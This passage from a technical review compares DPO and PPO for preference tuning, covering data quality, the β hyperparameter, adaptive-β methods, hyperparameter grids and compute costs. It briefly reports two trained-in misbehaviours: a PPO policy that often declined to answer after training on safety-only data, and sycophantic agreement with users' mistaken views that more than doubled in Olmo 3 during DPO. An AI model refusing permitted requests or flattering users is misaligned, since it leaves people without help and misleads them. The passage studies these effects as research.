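*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) isolated this fault by keeping the labels correct and varying the quality of the responses. For the stronger dataset, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A large "gold" reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the best as the chosen response, and the rejected response was a random one of the rest. For the weaker dataset, the language model wrote only two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response. A mixed dataset drew half its prompts from each. The researchers trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with DPO and PPO,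 five times each.

DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while PPO did about equally well on both. This is the clearest evidence that a reward model can reduce the effect of poor text. But PPO's overall reward was only comparable to DPO's. The experiment also used a tiny model, and it used the same gold reward model to choose the data and grade the results.

PPO probably suffers less from low-quality data because its reward model only needs to learn which of two responses is better. The policy then generates new responses, which can be better than any in the dataset. This protection is limited because the reward model may incorrectly score responses that are better than those it was trained on.

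Morimura and colleagues also explain why poor chosen responses should hurt DPO more than good rejected ones. If DPO suppresses a good response, the model still has many other good ones, but promoting a bad response lowers the probability of all the others.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, confirmed this with the SFT version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then combined the responses into different training sets. They scored each model by its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

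| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, replacing the best chosen responses with low-quality ones lowered the model's score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses lowered it by at most 2.9. Even the weakest combination doubled the SFT model's score, so DPO can still help when the responses are poor. But poor responses can lower scores on other tests. Training on the weakest Open Assistant 2 pairs reduced the model's score for following precise instructions from 74.3 to 66.5.

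Pan and colleagues also derive how β interacts with the text. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

The exponent 1/β magnifies every difference between the two distributions, including accidental ones. Suppose a response is 1.2 times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones. DPO's optimum multiplies its relative probability by 1.4 at β = 0.5, by 6 at β = 0.1 and by about 80 million at β = 0.01. Real runs stop long before reaching the last figure, but this magnification is why a low β needs better data.

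Morimura and colleagues' remedy, filtered DPO, adds a reward model to DPO. Before each epoch, the policy generates a response to every prompt, and the training code drops any pair whose chosen response gets a lower reward score than the policy's response. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed data matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality data.

They also tried a more realistic mixture, in which a quarter of the responses came from the Anthropic dataset and the SFT model generated the rest. Filtering raised the win rate over the SFT model from 54.3% to 62.8% for helpfulness and from 89.1% to 94.4% for harmlessness, with GPT-4o as the judge. Filtering removes some of DPO's simplicity, since it again requires a reward model and newly generated text.

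### Pairs that differ too much or too little

When two responses are very similar, judges often disagree about which is better, so the label carries little information. The gradients for the two responses also nearly cancel, and likelihood displacement is more likely. When the responses are very different, the label is usually right but easy to learn. The policy can widen the margin by learning superficial features, such as style. Because the labels almost all agree, the target margin also has no useful limit.

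Wu and colleagues tested how the difference between the chosen and rejected responses affects the choice of β, using the Anthropic conversations and Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They treated the original pairs as similar ("low gap"). They made very different ("high gap") pairs by keeping each chosen response and replacing the rejected one with the output of a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set.

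When the two responses in each pair were similar, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. When they were very different, a larger β tended to help. An equal mixture of both kinds of pair gave less regular results.

The target margins offer one explanation. If 60% of judges agree on a close pair, the target is 4 nats at β = 0.1 but only 0.8 at β = 0.5, so the policy has little to learn from that pair. For an easy pair with unanimous labels, the gradient at β = 0.5 fades at a fifth of the margin needed at β = 0.1, which stops the policy from moving much too far on a preference it has already learned.

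Wu and colleagues go further and equate a small gap with high-quality, informative data, but one of their later experiments casts doubt on this. Removing the 20% of pairs in each batch with the largest gradients improved the model more than their other filters did. They describe the removed pairs as having the smallest gap between the two responses and as "particularly prone to flipped noise". A small gap can therefore mean either a subtle, useful comparison or a wrong label.

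The paper uses "gap" in two senses, which causes part of the confusion. In the first experiment, the gap depends on where the rejected response came from. In the filtering experiment, it is the difference in implicit reward, which is β times the margin, so it depends on the current policy as well as on how the texts differ.

The first experiment also changed more than the gap. All the new rejected responses came from one small model, so the policy could learn to recognize that model's writing. The researchers assumed that these responses were worse than the chosen ones without comparing them, which is usually safe but not always.

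Too many easy pairs may cause a sudden failure. As Wu and colleagues raised the share of very different pairs, ordinary DPO's win rate changed as follows:

| Share of very different pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's win rate | 50.2% | 50.6% | 48.0% | 29.2% |

The fall at 40% is large, but the results don't include repeated runs at each share, so one bad run could be responsible.

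Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a large gap in quality is harmless in itself. They kept the chosen responses fixed and swapped the rejected ones to change the gap in reward-model scores. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. When they kept the gap about the same and improved the chosen responses, the win rate rose by 7 to 9 points. The problem in Wu and colleagues' data may instead come from rejected responses that all share one recognizable style.

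A reward model is trained on the same uninformative labels, but it can learn from a close pair without changing the probability of either response, so PPO avoids displacement at this stage. However, if the reward model has learned superficial features from easy pairs, the policy will exploit them.

### Responses unlike the model's own

DPO can lower its loss on text the policy would never write. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response a log-probability of −300, and training raises it to −280 without changing the rejected response. The margin is 20 nats, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The model still won't write that response, and the answers it does write change only as a side effect of the update.

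Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if their data cover the responses of every policy they might reach. For the same guarantee, online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best policy's responses, because it can generate other responses itself and apply the KL penalty to them. Coverage is always incomplete in practice, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that DPO must fail.

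Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by varying the model used as both the starting point for training and the reference model. One version of Llama 2 7B had SFT only on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, while the other had further SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF, which also supplied the preference pairs.

| Starting model | DPO, safe responses | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses | PPO, helpfulness |
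|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO's safety depended heavily on the starting model, while PPO was almost perfectly safe with either one. Both became more helpful by similar amounts after the extra SFT. Further training on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the mismatch is not the only possible cause of DPO's safety difference.

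The difference was even larger for code. When training started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B, the DPO model solved 0.24% of the APPS problems and the PPO model solved 13.8%. When it started from an SFT version, they solved 12.8% and 15.1%. With PPO, the model could learn from test results on programs it generated, even if it had never been trained on the dataset's solutions.

PPO with a learned reward model shifts the mismatch from the policy to the reward model. The policy trains on its own text, but the reward model has to score that text even if it looks unlike the preference data. The reward model worked well in the safety experiment, but Huang and colleagues' collapsed runs show that a weak one may not.

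### On-policy and offline pairs

DPO can also avoid the mismatch if it trains on responses generated by the policy itself. Xu and colleagues generated new responses with the SFT model trained on safe text and labeled them with a reward model. After one round of this iterative DPO, 86.7% of responses were safe, and after the second, 99.7% were, although they were still less helpful than PPO's. The method also uses PPO's reward model, so the gain may come from better labels as well as from training on the policy's own responses.

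Fresh text can also go in only one side of each pair. Pan and colleagues analyze a version of DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen responses and rejected responses written by the current policy. While βΔ is small, every pair has a gradient weight of about β/2, so the average update is close to

(β/2) × average of [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

The average of ∇ log π is zero over text that the policy samples from itself, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The rejected term therefore drops out, leaving ordinary SFT on the chosen responses plus a small correction for moving away from the reference model.

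Experimental results are consistent with this analysis. On UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. A team with excellent chosen responses may therefore gain little from generating rejected ones throughout training.

Adding a few on-policy responses to an offline dataset had a larger effect. Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected responses from the model itself:

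| Chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Most of the benefit came with the first 10%, and good chosen responses more than doubled that benefit. With high-quality chosen responses, however, the addition also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about two points. Pan and colleagues didn't test larger shares, because earlier studies had found that relying too much on on-policy data can make DPO training unstable.

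### Whether PPO suffers less

Xu and colleagues' filtering tests are the most direct comparison on flawed human data. They used a version of SafeRLHF in which the chosen response is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. If both are unsafe, DPO therefore trains the model towards an unsafe response. They first removed these pairs, then also removed pairs in which both responses were safe.

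| Training pairs | DPO, safe responses | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs of unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs of safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that preference data affects DPO more than PPO, which holds for safety in their tests but not for helpfulness. Across the filtering and starting-model tests, DPO's share of safe responses ranged from 55.4% to 95.8%, while PPO's ranged from 92.6% to 99.6%. In the filtering tests, however, PPO's helpfulness varied by almost 14 points and DPO's by about 5. When filtering left only safety data, PPO's reward model scored refusals higher, and the policy often declined to answer. PPO followed its reward model closely, which helped or hurt depending on whether the data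 rewarded the right behavior.

The two methods also started from different models in these tests. PPO's results match those of the run that started from the Alpaca model, while DPO's match those of the run that had further SFT on safe responses. The extra SFT probably helped DPO, so it doesn't explain PPO's steadier safety, but it makes the exact differences hard to interpret.

Xu and colleagues also tested less varied data by training on only one helpfulness subset of the Anthropic conversations. PPO's dialogue score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544, while the SFT model scored 0.532. PPO lost more points, but DPO lost a larger share of its improvement over the SFT model, about 86% compared with 62%, so whether PPO suffered less depends on the measure.

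Pan and colleagues and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* both state that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, and both cite the same three papers from 2024. One of these, by Morimura and colleagues, supports the claim for poor text. In another, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the choice between five datasets mattered as much for PPO as for DPO. Those datasets differed in prompts, labels and responses all at once, so PPO may still be less sensitive to one particular fault.

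## How β is chosen and adjusted in practice

Developers of open models usually keep the β from an earlier recipe and tune the learning rate instead. For its first OLMo model, for example, the Allen Institute for AI followed the Tülu 2 recipe, which *OLMo* (2024) lists as a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7 and three passes through the data.

The institute's later recipes use a length-normalized DPO loss, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares this loss with standard DPO and with SimPO, a length-normalized method that has no reference model. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *SmolTulu* (2024) adapts the recipe to a smaller model. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies it both to "Instruct" models, which answer directly, and to "Think" models, which reason at length first. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses the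 loss for two Japanese models.

| Model | Loss | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (2024) | DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 2e-7 |
| SmolTulu, two versions (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 8e-7 and 5e-7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 8e-8 |
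| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 7e-8 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B-A3B (2026) | DPO | 0.5 | 9e-7 |

The three Olmo 3 models all use a β of 5, but their learning rates differ by up to a factor of 14. Their developers varied only the learning rate and the amount of preference data, because performance rose and then fell, with a peak that depended on the task. For one of the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the same institute tried five learning rates from 8e-7 to 2.5e-6 and chose 2e-6, four times the rate used for Tülu 3 8B.

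With AdamW, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far a policy gets towards the margin that β sets. Tuning them therefore partly substitutes for tuning β, but it can't show that 5 is the best value of β. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) searched more widely, varying β, the learning rate and the batch size in separate sweeps for standard, length-normalized and online DPO.

Another training stage often follows DPO. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go from SFT to DPO and then to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. OLMo 2 follows the same order and used PPO for the last stage at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The PPO runs needed their own β, which was 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.03 or 0.1 in successive runs of the larger one.

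### β under a length-normalized loss

A β of 5 looks fifty times as strict as the usual 0.1, but the two numbers measure different things. The length-normalized loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) / |y_w| − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) / |y_l| ] )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. If both responses have L tokens, this is the standard DPO loss with β/L in place of β. A β of 5 is then equivalent to 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens, 0.01 for 500 tokens and 0.001 for 5,000 tokens. One setting thus gives every pair a different effective β, and long responses get the loosest constraint. This may be one reason why the Think models use such low learning rates, although their data and starting models also differ.

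When the two responses differ in length, no standard β is equivalent to a length-normalized one. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 400, and training makes every token in both about 1% less likely. The log-probabilities fall by 2 and 4 nats, so the standard margin grows by 2 nats and the loss falls, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. The length-normalized margin doesn't change, because both averages fall by 0.01.

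Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that even carefully matched per-token and per-response coefficients need not restrain KL divergence equally. Researchers also search different ranges of β for each kind of loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched from 0.01 to 0.3 for standard DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO. Some papers, such as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), use both the standard and the length-normalized DPO loss, so a reader has to check which loss a quoted β belongs to.

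Olmo 3's β of 5 may be roughly equivalent to values that work with the standard DPO loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on Olmo 3's Instruct preference data with standard DPO. Averaged over all benchmarks, the best β was 0.01 at every size. For responses of 500 tokens, Olmo 3's β of 5 would be equivalent to 0.01 in the standard loss.

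### Adding a likelihood term

Some recipes also add an SFT term to counter likelihood displacement. *GroupDPO* (2026) shows how much this term can matter. The experiment started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B and used a DPO variant that compares groups of eight responses to each prompt. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests at an earlier checkpoint and at the end of training.

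| Weight of SFT term | β | Earlier checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 38.2 (step 200) | 0.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 1 | 15 | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

Without the SFT term, the model could no longer solve any problems by the end. With the term, β hardly affected the score at the earlier checkpoint, but higher values reduced the later decline. The SFT term thus prevented the collapse, and a larger β made the choice of stopping point less important. The sweep did not include higher values of β without the SFT term, so a β of 10 might have prevented the collapse by itself.

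### β-DPO

Researchers have also tried adjusting β automatically during training instead of choosing a single value. Wu and colleagues developed the best-known method, β-DPO, after finding that the best β depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ. It raises β for batches that the policy already separates easily and lowers it for batches with close pairs.

The method starts from a base value β₀, normally 0.1. For each pair it computes the implicit reward gap M = β₀Δ. It also keeps a running average M₀ and a running standard deviation s of these gaps, both of which move a tenth of the way towards the latest batch at every step. The β for a batch is

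β = β₀ × [ 1 + α × (average M in the batch − M₀) ]

where α sets how strongly β responds. Before applying the formula, the code draws 80% of the batch at random and discards the rest. A pair's chance of being drawn is proportional to

exp( −(M − M₀)² / (2s²) )

so the discarded pairs are mostly those with unusually large or unusually negative gaps. A large gap suggests that the pair has little left to teach, and a strongly negative one may indicate a wrong label.

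As an example, take a batch of 64 pairs with an average margin of 20 nats, so that the average M is 2.0. The running average was 1.0 and becomes 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1. If the running standard deviation is now 1.05, a pair with a gap of 3.2 or −1.0 gets 14% of the weight of a pair at the average, and a pair with a gap of 5 gets 0.1%. The code draws 51 pairs. Suppose their average gap is 1.8, because the filter removed some very easy pairs. With α = 0.6,

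β = 0.1 × [ 1 + 0.6 × (1.8 − 1.1) ] = 0.142

If the next batch consists of close pairs with an average gap of 0.3, M₀ falls to 1.02 and β to 0.057.

Under this formula, β stays near β₀ for most of training, because the running average M₀ follows the batches and the difference in the brackets is usually small and changes sign. A developer who sets β₀ to 0.8 when the right value is 0.01 will therefore train at roughly 0.8 throughout. The formula as written also sets no lower limit on β, so at α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is more than 1.67 below M₀ would get a negative β, which would reward the policy for preferring the rejected responses.

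In Wu and colleagues' own tests, β-DPO improved on standard DPO. With Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic conversations, the win rate rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing β alone gave 55.2%, and filtering alone gave 53.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral 7B Instruct, although Mistral's uncorrected win rate fell by about one percentage point.

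Wu and colleagues also tried using the same rule to set a separate β for each pair, which worked badly. When 40% of the pairs had very different responses, standard DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the batch rule 34.9% and the per-pair rule only 16.8%. They found that the per-pair rule widened the spread of reward gaps, so outliers did more damage.

### A separate β for each pair

Two other methods do set β for each pair, but they use different information. One is ε-DPO, from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which makes small changes to β during training and adjusts it for each pair according to how poorly the policy distinguishes the better response from the worse one. The paper reports better results for ε-DPO than for β-DPO and most other modified DPO losses.

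He and colleagues fix every β before training starts. In their method, SP²DPO, a teacher model reads each pair and rates from 0 to 1 how large the difference in quality is and how confident it is that the label is right. The pair's β is then

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × magnitude × confidence

A clear factual error with a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a β of 0.22, while a debatable difference in style with a magnitude of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.07. In the default version, three teacher models each rate every pair using three prompts. The method takes each teacher's median over the prompts, then averages the medians. For the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, this requires about 540,000 calls to commercial models, though the ratings can be reused for any model trained on the same pairs.

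SP²DPO and β-DPO both raise β when two responses differ a lot. Wu and colleagues do this in β-DPO to make updates on such pairs more cautious, while He and colleagues do it in SP²DPO to make them stronger. Each is right for part of the run, because a higher β gives a pair more gradient weight at first but makes that weight shrink faster as the margin grows. A pair with β = 0.3 starts with ten times the gradient weight of a pair with β = 0.03, and AdamW can't cancel this difference because it is between pairs in the same batch. Once both margins pass about 10 nats, the pair with the lower β has more weight. SP²DPO therefore gives more weight to clear errors early in training and to doubtful pairs later, which is probably not what a developer would want.

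He and colleagues compared SP²DPO with the best of three standard DPO runs, which used β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They measured performance by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Best standard DPO | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version | Random β per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | – | 31.2% | – |
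| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% | 32.0% |

The default version came close to tuned DPO without a sweep for each model, and it beat random values of β on all three models where both were tested. This suggests that the teachers' ratings contain useful information. The "best version" column is less informative, because He and colleagues picked it by test score from at least nine combinations of teachers and prompts, compared with three settings for standard DPO. The DPO sweep also went no lower than 0.1, so it missed the smaller values that worked best in several other experiments.

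### LSC-DPO

Qu and colleagues use feedback, much as a thermostat does. LSC-DPO tries to keep the average βΔ near a target z*, so that the gradient weight σ(−βΔ) doesn't fade as the margins grow. After each batch with average margin m, the code sets

new β = β × exp( −η × (β × m − z*) )

where η is the speed of adjustment. If βm is above the target, β falls, and if it is below the target, β rises. Since the code multiplies β by a positive number, β can't become negative. The adjustment begins only once the gradient weight has fallen from its starting value of 0.5 to a threshold between 0.40 and 0.45.

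Suppose β is 0.01, the average margin m is 60 nats, the target z* is 0.4 and η is 0.1. Then βm is 0.6, which is 0.2 above the target, so β falls by 2% to 0.0098. If the margin stayed at 60 nats, β would settle at 0.4/60, or 0.0067. At a margin of 120 nats, it would settle at 0.0033. Qu and colleagues prove that this feedback is stable near the target if η × z* is less than 2, and their experimental results are consistent with this. With z* at 0.4, βm fluctuated widely when η was 5 and did not stay at the target when η was 8.

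In standard DPO, a fixed β sets the margin at which each label counts as satisfied. Under LSC-DPO, that margin grows as the policy approaches it, so the learning rate and the length of the run have more influence on how far the policy moves.

With β starting at 0.01, LSC-DPO scored 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 19.2% for standard DPO. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 22.1% and standard DPO 17.2%. Three schedules that lowered β along a fixed path between the same starting and final values scored 19.1% to 20.3% with Llama, so the feedback seems to account for part of the gain. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, LSC-DPO and standard DPO had almost the same average with both models.

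### Whether the adaptive methods remove the sensitivity

Qu and colleagues also started each method from five values of β, with Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback. The SFT model scored 6.8%.

| Starting β | Standard DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
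| 0.8 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

None of the methods removes the need to choose a good starting β. β-DPO's results were close to standard DPO's, as expected from a rule that keeps β near its base value, and were worse at a starting β of 0.01. ε-DPO improved on standard DPO at 0.05 and 0.1 but did no better at 0.8. LSC-DPO was clearly the most robust to the starting β, but its improvement over the SFT model still fell by about half as the starting β rose from 0.01 to 0.8. A high starting β shrinks the gradient weight early in the run, and the feedback takes time to bring β down.

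The comparison may understate how well β-DPO performs. Qu and colleagues used the settings its inventors recommend, which were developed around a β₀ of 0.1, but tested eight targets for their own method. Each method also tends to win in the paper that introduces it. The standard error of these win rates is a little over one point, so sampling error can't explain a fall from 16.6% to 6.9%.

Qu and colleagues propose a correction that recovers most of the performance LSC-DPO lost. It measures how much less gradient weight a run received early on than a reference run, then lowers z* to compensate. The correction raised the score for a starting β of 0.8 from 15.2% to 19.7%. However, the reference run started at 0.01, the value that already worked best, so a developer who has completed it has little reason to start another run at 0.8.

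LSC-DPO also replaces one sensitive setting, β, with another, z*. With Llama 3 8B, lowering z* from 0.40 to 0.30 cut the score from 22.7% to 14.7%, and at 0.20 the score was 4.3%, below that of the SFT model. With Qwen3-8B, the best z* was 0.35, and raising it to 0.40 removed about two-thirds of the advantage over standard DPO. The useful range of z* was similar for the two models, which is an advantage over β if it holds more widely, but two models of about the same size are little evidence that it does.

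The other methods add settings too:

| Method | How it sets β | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | From the average reward gap in each batch | β₀, α, the speed of the running averages, the share of pairs kept |
| ε-DPO | From small changes to β for each pair | Starting β, size of the change |
| SP²DPO | From teacher ratings before training | Lowest and highest β, teachers, prompts |
| LSC-DPO | By feedback on the average βΔ | Starting β, z*, η, threshold for starting |

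Some of these also need tuning. Wu and colleagues found that β-DPO worked best with α between 0.6 and 1.0. They also found that the best share of pairs to discard was 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 50% for the 410-million-parameter model, compared with a default of 20%.

### Tuning β and the learning rate together

A more direct approach is to search a small grid of β values and learning rates. Mahadik and colleagues ran the largest published study of such grids, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models. They trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They added combinations for some sizes and evaluated each model on eleven benchmarks.

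At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations in a 16-run grid were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. That gap is larger than DPO's best improvement over the SFT model, which was 176 points. Although the grid covered an ordinary-looking range, its worst combinations ended up below the SFT model.

Settings that worked well for one model size or dataset were often a poor guide to another. The nine combinations ranked similarly for the two smallest models and similarly among the three largest, but the ranking tended to reverse between the two groups. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the combination that did best on Olmo 3's data was also the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. The best β on Olmo 3's data was the lowest value in the grid, so a lower one might have done better. Mahadik and colleagues advise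 extending a grid when the best setting lies on its edge.

Validation loss did not help find good settings. Its rank correlation with benchmark performance was between 0.10 and 0.18, and at 0.6 billion parameters the combination with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks. This is partly because losses at different β aren't comparable, but the correlation was unreliable even among runs with the same β. Chat benchmarks agreed with one another much better than tests of knowledge and reasoning did. The best settings also differed between the two groups. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4e-7 for chat and 2e-6 for the other tests.

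Short runs were more useful. After 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. A developer could train nine combinations that far and finish only the best three, which takes about as much compute as five full runs. Each combination had only one seed, so small differences between neighbours in the grid may be chance. Rerunning the best combination with another seed would give some idea of how much results vary by chance.

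### What to check during a run

The chosen response's probability is the easiest quantity to monitor, because the training code already computes it. The standard code that Lambert's textbook reproduces records the chosen and rejected rewards, which are β times the log-ratios between the trained model and the reference model. To compare runs with different β, a developer has to divide these rewards by β. A chosen reward of −0.5 means that the response's log-probability has fallen 5 nats below the reference model's at β = 0.1, but 50 nats below it at β = 0.01.

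KL divergence takes more work to measure. In DPO, β sets the KL distance only for the ideal solution, although Lambert writes that it sets the distance explicitly, so a developer has to measure the distance on generated text. This requires loading the reference model again even if the code stored its probabilities in advance, because the stored values cover only the responses in the dataset.

Someone also has to read or test the generated text, for example to check its length, whether responses end properly and whether they follow the required format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that a model trained with DPO at a low β stopped producing valid output for an audio tool, while GRPO kept every output valid even with no KL penalty. GRPO had an advantage because its reward explicitly penalized invalid output.

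Standard benchmarks can miss changes in behaviour. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken view, more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had helped to judge caused less sycophancy than training only on the other main part of the data, where an automatic rule chose the better response. If a check reveals a behaviour problem, the cause may therefore be the data, and changing β may be the wrong remedy.

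### What this costs compared with PPO

The compute needed for a grid depends mainly on the size of the dataset. For Qwen3-8B on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Mahadik and colleagues used 169 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train all nine combinations, or about 19 for each. Testing them and their intermediate checkpoints with two judges took another 86. On Olmo 3's 259,000 pairs, 15 combinations took 1,578 GPU-hours to train and 500 to test. Evaluation is a substantial part of the total, and a developer could reduce it by testing fewer checkpoints with one judge.

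Ivison and colleagues' training times for a 13-billion-parameter model allow a rough comparison with PPO. With their slower PPO set-up, one PPO run and its reward model took about as long as a full grid of nine DPO runs would, and about twice as long as a grid that stops the weaker runs early. With their faster set-up, on similar hardware, the PPO run and its reward model would take about as long as two or three DPO runs, so either grid would take longer.

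Comparing a tuned DPO model with a single PPO run is also unfair, because PPO may need its own search, as the different β values for OLMo 2 suggest. Each PPO trial takes more compute than a DPO trial, so a team that tunes both methods equally carefully will usually use less compute on DPO.

DPO probably has a clearer advantage in labour, although the difference is harder to measure. Every run in a DPO grid uses the same short program with two numbers changed, and the runs can proceed in parallel without supervision. PPO requires someone to train and check a reward model, keep the value network accurate and work out which part is at fault when a run fails. However, PPO doesn't require generating text and measuring KL divergence as a separate step.
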